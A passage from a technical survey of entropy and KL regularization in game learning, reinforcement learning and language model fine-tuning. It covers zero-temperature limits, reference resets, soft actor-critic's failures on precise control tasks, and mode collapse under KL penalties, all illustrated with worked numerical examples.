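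Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, describe the process for two players. In the stag hunt, a hunter revising at mutual Stag would lose 1 by switching, so she switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)). If she switches and then revises again before her partner does, she almost certainly returns to Stag, but if her partner revises first, he almost certainly joins her at Hare. About half of these switches therefore lead to mutual Hare, which takes about 2exp(1/τ) revisions to reach on average. Leaving mutual Hare takes about 2exp(3/τ) revisions, because a hunter who switches alone there loses 3.

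In the long run, the odds of finding the hunters at mutual Hare rather than mutual Stag equal the ratio of these two waiting times, exp(2/τ).

| Temperature τ | Long-run odds of Hare over Stag | Average revisions from Stag to Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 44,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 billion |

Lowering the temperature makes the long-run prediction more certain, but play takes longer to reach it. The limits in time and temperature therefore do not commute. If time goes to infinity first and the temperature then goes to zero, the hunters are at mutual Hare. If the temperature goes to zero first, hunters who start at mutual Stag stay there for any fixed number of revisions.

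For hunters who start at mutual Stag and revise N times, the switch between the two predictions occurs at a temperature of roughly 1/log(N/2), or about 0.076 for a million revisions. The hunters' behavior does not change abruptly at 0.279, where the equations for average play bifurcate. At τ = 0.25, just below that temperature, the average wait is only about 110 revisions.

When the temperature falls during play, the outcome depends on how fast it falls. If it is c/log t at revision t, the chance of a mistake at mutual Stag is about t^(−1/c). These chances add up to infinity if c is at least 1, and the hunters are then certain to leave mutual Stag eventually. If c is below 1, the temperature falls faster, the sum is finite, and they may stay there for ever. With c just below 1, the temperature is still nearly 0.05 after a billion revisions.

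Auletta and colleagues call a distribution metastable if play that starts there remains close to it for a long time. In this game, the time it takes for the starting point's influence to become negligible grows in proportion to 1 + exp(1/τ). Over much shorter periods, the starting point predicts behaviour better than the long-run odds do. If one hunter starts with Stag and the other with Hare, they are about equally likely to reach either equilibrium first, so the best medium-term prediction gives mutual Stag and mutual Hare equal probability.

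In some games, play settles quickly even at a low temperature. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player is doing, so both players defect soon after each has revised once. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) proves that in games with dominant strategies the convergence time stays bounded as the temperature falls. Long waits arise when players have to pass through outcomes that are bad for them individually.

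As Auletta and colleagues explain, Blume had already shown that long-run play in two-player, two-action coordination games concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players* (Miękisz, 2002) also considers the limit of many players. It distinguishes stochastic stability, where the number of players is fixed and the noise goes to zero, from ensemble stability, where the noise is low but fixed and the number of players goes to infinity. With many players, someone is always making a mistake even if each player rarely does, so a result about vanishing noise in a small group need not apply to a large population.

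### Resetting the reference policy

In two-player zero-sum games, players can reach an exact equilibrium without lowering the temperature. Each player receives a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, as in the fine-tuning of language models. The players learn the equilibrium of this penalized game, use their equilibrium policies as the new reference policies, and repeat.

The penalty helps because learning may not converge without it. Kianercy and Galstyan note that in matching pennies at zero temperature, the players' strategies cycle around the equilibrium forever. A positive temperature makes play converge, but usually to a point away from the Nash equilibrium. Resetting the reference removes this bias.

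Suppose Column pays Row 4 when they play Top and Left, 1 when they play Bottom and Right, and nothing otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability 1/5, and Column plays Left with the same probability. With the temperature fixed at 0.5 and uniform initial references, solving the penalized game repeatedly gives the following probabilities.

| Solution | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
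|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.205 |
| 6 | 0.205 | 0.206 |
| 8 | 0.201 | 0.198 |
| Nash | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The first solution is the ordinary logit QRE. With a uniform reference, one would have to lower the temperature to about 0.007 to get as close to Nash equilibrium as the eighth solution is.

The bias vanishes because, once resets stop changing the reference, the players are at a Nash equilibrium whatever the temperature. As in a single decision with a KL penalty, the solution multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(u(a)/τ) and rescales. If the result equals the reference, the exponential must be the same for every action in use, so these actions have equal payoffs. An unused action cannot have a higher payoff, because its odds would then have grown at each reset. These two conditions define a Nash equilibrium.

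For a single decision with fixed payoffs, solving k times multiplies the softmax weights together, which gives the same policy as dividing the temperature by k. In a game, the opponent's policy changes between resets, so the result depends on the whole sequence of payoffs.

Perolat and colleagues developed this method in 2020 and used it in DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. Their 2022 paper *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* reports that DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online platform with expert human players. DeepNash uses neural networks to approximate each step, so the convergence proof does not guarantee that its final policy is an equilibrium.

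Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues presented in 2023, combines learning and regularization in one update. With step size η, a player moves from policy π to a new policy proportional to

(π(a) π₀(a)^(ητ) exp(ηu(a)))^(1/(1 + ητ)).

The reference π₀ is the magnet, which pulls every update towards itself. Setting the new policy equal to the old one and rearranging gives the same softmax formula as before. With a fixed uniform magnet and small enough steps, the method therefore converges to a logit QRE in two-player zero-sum games. To approach a Nash equilibrium, one can lower τ over time or let the magnet follow the current policy. Sokota and colleagues report that in small games the method was competitive with counterfactual regret minimization, the standard family of algorithms for games with hidden information.

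Later work suggests that much of the benefit comes from regularization in general. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph and colleagues compared learning algorithms in games small enough to compute how much a perfect opponent could win against each policy. Specialized game-theoretic methods did no better than generic policy-gradient methods. In a 2025 paper on Stratego, Sokota and colleagues claim that a program trained for a few thousand dollars plays far better than the best humans. The program also searches ahead during play, so its strength can't be attributed to the learning rule alone.

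Resetting does not remove the selection problem in games with several equilibria. In the stag hunt at τ = 1, starting from a uniform reference, the first solution puts probability 0.059 on Stag and the second puts 0.003, so the sequence goes to mutual Hare, as the principal branch does.

In other games, this process leads to new outcomes that depend on the temperature at which the players learn. In one such game, Row's action T is better than B only when Column plays R by mistake. Each reset multiplies Column's odds of playing R by exp(−1/τ) and slightly increases Row's preference for T. Column's mistakes become rare so quickly that these increases have a finite sum. Row ends up playing T 61 per cent of the time at a fixed temperature of 1, and about 51 per cent at 0.2. Higher temperatures bring the figure closer to two thirds but never above it. All of these outcomes are exact Nash equilibria.

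## Decision processes with tied or nearly tied policies

A selection problem can arise even for a single agent acting over several steps, because many decision processes have several optimal policies and the zero-temperature limit is only one of them. For a single decision with a uniform reference policy, the limit gives tied actions equal probability, but over several steps it often gives some tied actions much higher probability than others.

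Suppose an agent first goes left or right. The room on the left has n doors, the room on the right has one, and every door gives a reward of 1. All routes are optimal, and an agent that breaks ties evenly at each step goes left half the time.

An agent with an entropy bonus at each step behaves differently. The soft value of the room on the left is τ log(n exp(1/τ)), which equals 1 + τ log n, while the soft value of the room on the right is 1. The odds of going left are therefore

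exp((1 + τ log n − 1)/τ) = n.

The temperature cancels, so the odds are n to 1 at every temperature and in the zero-temperature limit. The agent takes each of the n + 1 complete routes equally often. If a discount factor γ applies to the second step, the odds are n^γ to 1, or about 6.5 to 1 with eight doors and γ = 0.9.

Now suppose going left carries a penalty of 0.1, with eight doors on that side. Going right is the only optimal first move, but the odds of going left are 8 exp(−0.1/τ), so left is more likely than right whenever τ exceeds 0.1/log 8, or about 0.048.

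| Temperature τ | Goes left | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.052 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.00004 |

At the higher temperatures, the agent usually gives up 0.1 in reward to reach a room with more doors, even though the extra doors lead to no additional reward. This preference for having more options comes entirely from the noise and appears with a single fixed reward function, whereas theorems about power-seeking concern optimal policies across many reward functions.

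Whether the preference is a mistake depends on what the noise represents. If each door carries a random bonus that the agent sees on entering the room, the agent on the left can take the best of eight draws, which averages τ log 8 more than a single draw. Giving up 0.1 for that is sensible when τ is above 0.048. If the noise stands for errors, the agent gains nothing from the eight doors and loses the 0.1.

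The preference also depends on how the designer writes the regularizer. For a single choice, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty from a uniform reference differ by the constant τ log n, so they lead to the same policy. Over several steps, n can vary from room to room, and then τ log n no longer cancels. With a KL penalty from uniform play, an agent in either the eight-door room or the one-door room can open doors at random without penalty. Both rooms then have a soft value of 1, so if going left doesn't reduce the reward, the agent is equally likely to choose either room.

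The KL penalty does produce a preference when the rooms differ in their share of good actions. If both rooms have eight doors, and all eight are good on the left but only one is good on the right, an agent in the right room has to depart from uniform play to favor the good door. The limiting odds of going left are again 8 to 1.

### Which optimal policy the limit selects

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in any process with finitely many states and actions, the limit is the optimal policy with the smallest total KL penalty, provided that at least one optimal policy has a finite penalty. The total weights each state by how often the policy visits it, after discounting.

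The first version of the two rooms, with an entropy bonus and no cost, illustrates the rule. If the agent goes left with probability p, its total entropy is the entropy of the first choice plus p log n. This sum is largest at p = n/(n + 1), so the odds of going left are n to 1.

Müller and Cayci prove the same rule in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* and show that it also applies to some training without regularization. They study natural policy gradient, a training method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. When this method runs in continuous time from the reference policy, the policy at training time 1/τ is exactly the one that is optimal with a KL penalty at temperature τ. An agent trained this way for reward alone therefore ends at the same optimal policy as one whose temperature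 falls to zero.

In the example of the two rooms with eight doors each, every door on the left pays 1, while on the right one door pays 1 and the other seven pay nothing. An agent that starts from uniform play opens a wrong door seven times in eight on the right and never on the left. Left therefore earns more at first, and training shifts the agent towards it. As the agent learns which door pays on the right, left's advantage shrinks to zero, but the earlier shift remains. The log odds of going left grow at a rate equal to the current chance of a wrong door on the right. Over all of training, they grow by log 8, so the odds end at 8 to 1.

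The result assumes exact gradients, a separate probability for every action in every state, and policies that reach every state. A neural network trained on samples may take a different path and end at another optimal policy.

With continuous actions, the limit may not be optimal. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns 1 for exactly one half and 0 for anything else. A uniform reference policy has zero probability of picking exactly one half, and a KL penalty cannot raise a probability of zero. The regularized policy is therefore uniform at every temperature and earns nothing. Reinforcement learning programs commonly draw continuous actions from a normal or similar distribution, which also gives that exact number zero probability. The problem disappears if small changes in an action have only small effects on value, because actions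 near the best one are then almost as good.

The policies may also fail to converge in continuous problems, even when the action values do. Jhaveri and colleagues show that the soft values approach a limit as the temperature falls, with errors roughly proportional to τ under an assumption about the reference policy. Softmax divides those errors by τ, so their effect on the action probabilities need not vanish. The preference for the eight-door room arises in this way, since the bonus τ log 8 goes to zero but its effect on the odds does not. In finite problems the effect of the errors converges, but Jhaveri and colleagues know of no such guarantee for continuous ones.

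### Separate temperatures for values and choices

The temperature decoupling gambit calculates action values at a temperature σ, chooses actions at a higher temperature τ, and lets σ/τ go to zero as both temperatures fall. It is called a gambit because it gives up some performance on the regularized objective to gain convergence.

In the rooms with n doors on the left, one on the right and no cost, the bonus for the left is now σ log n. Softmax divides this bonus by τ, so the odds of going left are n^(σ/τ). With eight doors and σ = τ², the odds are 1.23 to 1 at τ = 0.1 and 1.02 to 1 at τ = 0.01, and they approach 1 to 1. In general, the limit is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions in each state, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Jhaveri and colleagues prove this provided the reference policy keeps some minimum probability on the best actions, which holds in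 finite problems where the reference gives every action a positive probability.

The method also reduces the preference for penalized options at positive temperatures. If going left carries a penalty of 0.1 and σ = τ², the agent prefers left only when τ is above about 0.22, compared with 0.048 for the ordinary method. However, Jhaveri and colleagues do not give a convergence rate for the policy, so their theorem does not determine how low the temperatures must be in a particular problem.

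An advantage of the decoupled limit is that a designer can control it through the reference policy. Jhaveri and colleagues consider an action that the designer wants the agent to take only when necessary, such as using a controversial phrase in generated text. The designer can give the action a low reference probability to discourage it, but under the ordinary limit the agent may still choose it often if following the reference policy afterwards is optimal.

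For example, suppose an unwanted action and its alternative are both optimal, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 1 per cent and 99 per cent. After the unwanted action, the agent can follow the reference policy for ever without losing reward. After the alternative, only one of two actions is optimal at each later step, and the reference policy gives it a probability of one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, the unwanted action has a probability of 84 per cent in the ordinary limit and 1 per cent in the decoupled limit.

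### How far the limit can favour one action

Jhaveri and colleagues demonstrate the difference between the two limits in a process with three states, two actions, a uniform reference and a discount factor of 0.9. They estimate the policies with soft Q-learning, which updates soft action values from sampled steps. The ordinary and decoupled policies differ in only one state, where both actions are optimal. The decoupled policy approaches an even split between these actions. They describe the ordinary policy as collapsing onto one of them.

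The exact policy cannot collapse completely onto one of the two tied actions. Let D₁ and D₂ be the smallest discounted total KL penalties, in units of τ, that an optimal policy can have after each action. The limiting odds of the first action over the second are then exp(γ(D₂ − D₁)). With two actions and a uniform reference, the penalty at each step lies between 0, for an even mix, and log 2, for a deterministic choice. The discounted total lies between 0 and log 2/(1 − γ), which is 10 log 2 for γ = 0.9. The exponent is at most 0.9 × 10 log 2 = 9 log 2, so the odds are at most 2⁹, or 512 to 1. The same bound applies at every positive temperature, because the soft value of a state is always between 0 and 10τ log 2 below its true optimal value.

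A three-state process can reach this bound. One action must lead to a state where both actions remain optimal forever, and the other to a state where only one action is ever optimal. The less likely action then has a probability of 1/513, or about 0.2 per cent, which would be hard to tell from zero on a graph. The result is best described as a strong preference of at most 512 to 1. Higher estimated odds would be caused by errors in the learned values. The bound depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 it is 2⁹⁹, about 6 × 10²⁹, so for a more patient agent the difference between a preference and a collapse may not matter in practice.

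Optimal policies can differ in risk. In another example, with a discount factor of one half, one action gives a certain return of 2 and another gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, so an agent that maximizes average return is indifferent between them. As the temperature fell to one billionth, the ordinary method reached different return distributions with 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while the decoupled method came close to its intended distribution.

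Rounding errors may explain this. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers differ by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. At a temperature of 10⁻⁹, an error of that size in one action's value multiplies its odds by about e²⁴⁰, enough to decide the choice. The decoupled method calculated values at the same temperature but chose actions at about 3 × 10⁻⁵, where the same error changes the odds by less than 1 per cent.

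### How errors add up over many steps

The bound of τ log n on lost reward for a single choice among n actions extends to many steps by the same argument. The entropy bonus is at most τ log n at each step, so the discounted reward that the regularized policy gives up is at most

τ log n × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = τ log n / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this is a hundred times the bound for a single choice. To see whether the actual loss can be that large, suppose a robot stands next to an exit that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Its eight other moves give no reward and leave it where it is. Solving for the regularized policy with the same γ and an entropy bonus at each step gives the following results.

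| Temperature τ | Exits at each step | Average discounted reward | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 95% | 0.999 | 0.44 |
| 0.004 | 35% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.0045 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.03% | 0.03 | 1.10 |

At τ = 0.005 the robot waits about 2,900 steps on average and loses nearly all of the reward. Discounting reduces its return by about 0.01 for each extra step it waits, but choosing randomly among eight moves earns a bonus of τ log 8. The bonus exceeds this loss when τ is above about 0.0048. In a single choice between one option worth 1 and eight worth 0, mistakes would be negligible at τ = 0.005.

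An entropy bonus therefore rewards the robot for prolonging the task. A penalty on KL divergence from uniform play does not, because it never adds to the reward. With this penalty and the same temperature of 0.005, the robot exits at each step with probability 88 per cent.

Müller and Cayci prove that at low temperatures the loss falls much faster than the linear bound. It is proportional to exp(−Δ/τ), apart from a factor that grows at most polynomially in 1/τ, where Δ is positive and depends on the process. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no better exponential rate is possible.

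In the two rooms where going left carries a penalty of 0.1, the loss at low temperatures is about 0.8 exp(−0.1/τ), so Δ is 0.1. At τ = 0.01 the actual loss is 0.00004, while the argument behind the linear bound gives 0.022. The loss falls this fast only when the temperature is low compared with the penalty. If the penalty were 0.001, the agent would still prefer going left at any temperature above 0.0005. An exponential rate therefore guarantees little at a given temperature when some policies are nearly tied, although in this two-step process the near-tie also limits the loss to 0.001.

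Müller and Cayci also use the exponential rate to choose a temperature for training. After k updates of size η, the remaining training error of regularized natural policy gradient shrinks like exp(−τηk), while the error from regularization shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ). Raising the temperature therefore speeds up training but makes the final policy worse. Setting τ proportional to 1/√k balances the two errors, and the total error then falls exponentially in √k. Without regularization, the error of the exact method falls like exp(−Δηk), which is eventually faster. An entropy bonus is thus unnecessary for fast long-run convergence in this idealized setting, though it may help at the start or when the agent has to learn from samples.

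### Control tasks that need precise actions

Flying a small drone or steering a car at speed can require a narrow range of actions at critical moments. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) argue that an entropy bonus can lead an agent away from such moments and towards states where all actions are equally mediocre.

The simplest example has actions between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, the reward is 1 for actions between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for all others. In the bad state, the reward is −1 for every action. At a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the soft value is −0.603 for first actions leading to the good state and −0.304 for those leading to the bad one. The regularized agent therefore prefers the bad state, although acting correctly in the good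 state gives a reward 2 higher than any action in the bad state.

The calculation is the same as for the rooms and doors. The range of equally good actions is ten times as wide in the bad state, and going there reduces the reward by 2, so the agent prefers the bad state when the temperature is above 2/log 10, or about 0.87. With the same rewards and a temperature of 0.2, the agent would favour the good state by about 2,000 to 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the rewards can always make the example work at another temperature.

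Zhang and colleagues trained two widely used algorithms on this example: soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes an entropy bonus, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which had none in their experiments. PPO learned to enter the good state, while SAC learned to enter the bad state almost every time. The entropy bonus explains only part of SAC's result. The exact regularized policy enters the bad state only 57 per cent of the time, and the soft values they calculate for SAC's learned behaviour would give about 77 per cent. The rest must come from the learning process or from SAC's restriction to policies based on a single bell curve.

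The general construction can mislead a regularized agent in any decision process with continuous actions. It inserts an extra state before each state that the agent could reach next from a chosen state. In the extra state, some actions continue to the original next state and others end the task. Adjusting the width of each group of actions and the reward for ending the task can give the extra state any soft value. The regularized policy at the chosen state can therefore be made to match any desired distribution, while the policy that maximizes reward stays the same. Applied at every state, the construction can make the regularized policy match the worst policy in the original process.

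This is consistent with the theorems about the zero-temperature limit, which hold the process fixed and lower the temperature. The construction fixes the temperature first and then builds a process that misleads the agent at that temperature. In a finite process where the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, a low enough temperature always leads to nearly optimal reward, but no single positive temperature is low enough for every process.

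Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse on three with complicated dynamics: steering a car along a path at speed, flying a four-rotor drone and walking with a four-legged robot. The need for precision made a large difference in the drone task. SAC learned to fly when it controlled only total thrust and pitch, but when the controller had to set the speeds of all four rotors, SAC failed and PPO succeeded.

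SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, including how they reuse past data, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. A better test is a modified version of SAC that learns action values both with and without the entropy bonus from later steps. In states where the two values disagree strongly, it updates the policy using the values without that bonus. The policy still gets a bonus for randomness in its current action. This resembles decoupling the temperatures, because the agent stops counting future options but still chooses randomly. The scores below are averages with standard deviations, and higher is better.

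| Algorithm | Car | Drone | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Modified SAC | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The modification raised the average score on both the car and the drone, which supports the claim that the bonus for future options hurt performance. The evidence is clearer for the drone, where scores also varied much less between runs. For the car, the improvement over ordinary SAC is about 750, which is smaller than ordinary SAC's standard deviation and only slightly larger than the modified version's. Adjusting one temperature for all states helped the car but hurt the drone, so the problem may lie in particular states rather than in the overall level of noise. A similar modification to soft Q-learning, another entropy-based algorithm,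 also raised its average scores on both tasks.

The modified algorithm is more a diagnostic tool than a practical replacement. Zhang and colleagues note that it must compare the two sets of values across the available actions in each state, which becomes unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

### Exploration and robustness

SAC did better than PPO on the other three tasks, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same distortion of action values. In one task, an agent must reach a goal behind a wall. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, which at first favours moving straight towards the wall. PPO settled in front of the wall and its actions became less random, which made it less likely to find a way round. The entropy bonus led SAC towards the ends of the wall, and it reached the goal.

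The hopping robot benefited in a similar way. At one point in training, SAC leaned the robot further forward than would have maximized its own estimate of reward. The move was risky, but it led to states from which the robot could learn to get more reward. Unlike the car and the drone, the robot could recover from an early mistake.

Entropy can also make training easier without leading the agent to new states. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) examined how perturbing a policy's parameters changes its reward. They found that optimizing a policy is difficult even with exact gradients, because of the shape of the reward landscape. In some environments, more random policies made the landscape smoother and connected separate local optima, which allowed larger training steps. The effect did not appear in every environment, and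 it concerns the training process rather than which policy is best at the end. A designer could therefore use a high temperature early in training and a low one later.

There is also an argument for keeping some entropy in the final policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an agent with an entropy bonus also protects itself against certain unfavourable changes to its task. For a single decision at a temperature of 1, the argument rests on the identity

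H(π) = min over Δ of [log Σ exp(Δ(a)) − Σ π(a)Δ(a)].

Suppose an adversary subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action a but must compensate the agent with log Σ exp(Δ(a)). By the identity, reward plus entropy equals the agent's expected total when the adversary chooses the most damaging Δ. The adversary can concentrate on one action if the agent always picks it, but no single reduction does much harm if the agent spreads its choices over n tied actions.

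On this reading, giving up 0.1 to reach the room with eight doors insures the agent against a change in the doors' rewards. But the agent will give up as much as τ log 8 whether the doors are unreliable or certain to yield 1, so the amount is not based on evidence about that risk. The protection also covers only the changes that the adversary's costs allow, and a drone that needs one exact thrust to stay in the air may be in more danger from its own randomness than from a change in its rewards.

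Eysenbach and Levine (2019) prove in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that for any collection of possible reward functions, some other reward function makes the regularized policy optimal in the worst case over that collection. Their proof takes a policy π* that is already robust and sets the reward of each action to log π*(a). At a temperature of 1, the soft value of every state is then the logarithm of the sum of its action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. No state has a higher value because it offers more options, so the agent chooses each action with exactly the probability π* gives it. As they acknowledge, finding this reward requires solving the robust problem first.

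## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

When a developer fine-tunes a language model with a KL penalty, the reference policy π₀ is normally an earlier version of the model. This policy is far from uniform, giving fluent English a much higher probability than random characters. The zero-temperature limit therefore depends on the probabilities under π₀, including which of several correct answers was more likely.

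An answer y is a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reward model or an automatic checker gives the finished answer a score, r(y). Programs often apply the penalty token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The penalty for each token is τ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the reference. These penalties add up to τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over a whole answer, so one can treat the model as making a single choice among complete answers. Most papers on the subject write β for the temperature τ.

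### The best policy over whole answers

The formula for a single choice with a KL penalty also applies to whole answers. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the objective, so r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute for a real model, but it cancels from the odds of one answer against another:

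π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/τ).

As τ goes to zero, only the answers with the highest reward remain, and they keep their reference odds, as tied actions do in a single choice. If three correct solutions had probabilities 0.3, 0.03 and 0.003 before fine-tuning, their probabilities in the limit are 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009.

"Best" here means best among the answers the reference can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. *DreOPD* (2026), which uses the same formula for another class of generative models, proves that when rewards are bounded, the optimum and the reference have the same set of possible outputs.

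The reference probabilities can outweigh a small difference in reward. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of 0.01, while answer B has a reward of 0.9 and a reference probability of 0.5. The odds of A against B are then 0.02 exp(0.1/τ).

| Temperature τ | A | B | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 70.4% | 28.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 12.9% | 87.1% | below 0.0001% |
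| 0.02 | 74.8% | 25.2% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.2% | below 0.0001% |

At τ = 0.1, the odds of A against B are about 0.054, and A is more likely than B only when τ is below 0.1/log 50, or about 0.026. Above that temperature, the optimal stochastic policy usually gives an answer that an argmax policy would never give. Always answering A would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or about 4.6, so the penalty at τ = 0.1 would be 0.46.

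*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy falls short of the maximum objective value, τ log Z, by exactly τ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy π*. At τ = 0.1, the policy that always answers A falls 0.297 short. The policy that always answers B falls only 0.005 short, even though the optimal policy answers A about one time in twenty. A training run can therefore come very close to the maximum without reproducing the optimal policy's probabilities.

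### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty used so far, KL(π‖π₀), is the reverse KL. It averages over the trained policy's answers, while the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference's. Many researchers expect a reverse KL penalty to concentrate the policy on one group of good answers ("mode seeking") and a forward KL penalty to spread it over all of them ("mass covering").

When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this behavior does not carry over to a flexible policy, which can match both peaks under either measure. On their account, whether such a policy covers both peaks depends on the shape of the target that the objective defines.

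With a forward KL penalty, they show that the optimum is

π(y) = τ π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the number above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For A and B at τ = 0.1, solving for Λ gives 1.0022. The policy then gives A 46 per cent, B 49 per cent and the worthless answers 5 per cent, compared with 5.2, 94.8 and 0.01 per cent under reverse KL. The forward penalty has made the policy more even between the two good answers, at the price of more bad ones. At τ = 0.01 it also concentrates on A, with 94.5 per cent.

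*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains the difference by showing that a forward penalty with reward r has the same optimum as a reverse penalty with reward −τ log(Λ − r). The transformed reward stretches differences near the top of the scale. In the example, it increases A's lead over B from 0.1 to 0.39.

Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference, whichever penalty is used, so forward KL does not guarantee even coverage either. But it can give some probability to top-scoring answers that the reference never produces. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GX-Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that GRPO may estimate the forward KL by accident.

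### How a model loses good answers

In mode collapse, a model keeps giving only one or a few of the many good answers available. GX-Chen and colleagues trace it to two properties of the target distribution. First, at a temperature of τ = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. Second, if two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay as they were before fine-tuning, however low the temperature, so the rarer answer remains rarer.

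A test of the formula used a small example with two peaks, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the preferred peak changes at a temperature of 0.132. In training, the change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with positive reference probability keeps a positive probability. This seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but each claim is correct under its own definition. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Their definition is closer to what people want from a varied model, since no user will ever see an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, even though that probability is positive.

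Their clearest experiment with a language model is harder to reconcile with the formula. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. The base model favoured 1. With an ordinary KL penalty and temperatures from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1.

If a base model favours 1 by two to one, the optimal policy favours it by the same ratio at every temperature. A policy that nearly always outputs 2 therefore cannot be optimal for a base model that favours 1, yet some runs ended with such a policy. The later version of the work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), claims that the objective itself causes the collapse regardless of the training algorithm. That holds when rewards differ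 or the reference is already lopsided, but in this task the algorithm must have contributed.

Without a KL penalty, training can increasingly favour one correct answer over another, even with exact gradients. Suppose a model initially puts 40 per cent probability on answer 1, 20 per cent on answer 2 and 40 per cent on badly formatted replies, with a separate softmax parameter for each. Both answers are correct. Ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward raises their parameters in proportion to their current probabilities, so the more common answer gains faster. When badly formatted replies have fallen to 1 per cent, the odds of 1 against 2 have risen from 2:1 to about 8:1. At 0.1 per cent they are about 23:1, and they keep growing without limit. Natural policy gradient would keep them at 2:1.

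Real training also estimates the gradient from samples. If a batch happens to make the rarer answer more common, the same mechanism can then reinforce that answer, which may be why some runs settled on 2. The KL penalty only weakly pulls the policy back. With a base that favours 1 by two to one and τ = 0.001, the objective is only 0.0004 below its maximum when the policy always answers 1, and 0.0011 below when it always answers 2.

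*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting this existing pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more. The probabilities then converge to values proportional to the rewards, which for A and B would be 53 and 47 per cent if they were the only outcomes. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes a different update that gives each action only a finite total amount of reinforcement.

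### Changing the reward to keep variety

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the standard objective and change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as its anchor z the good answer with the highest reference probability. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + τ(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)),

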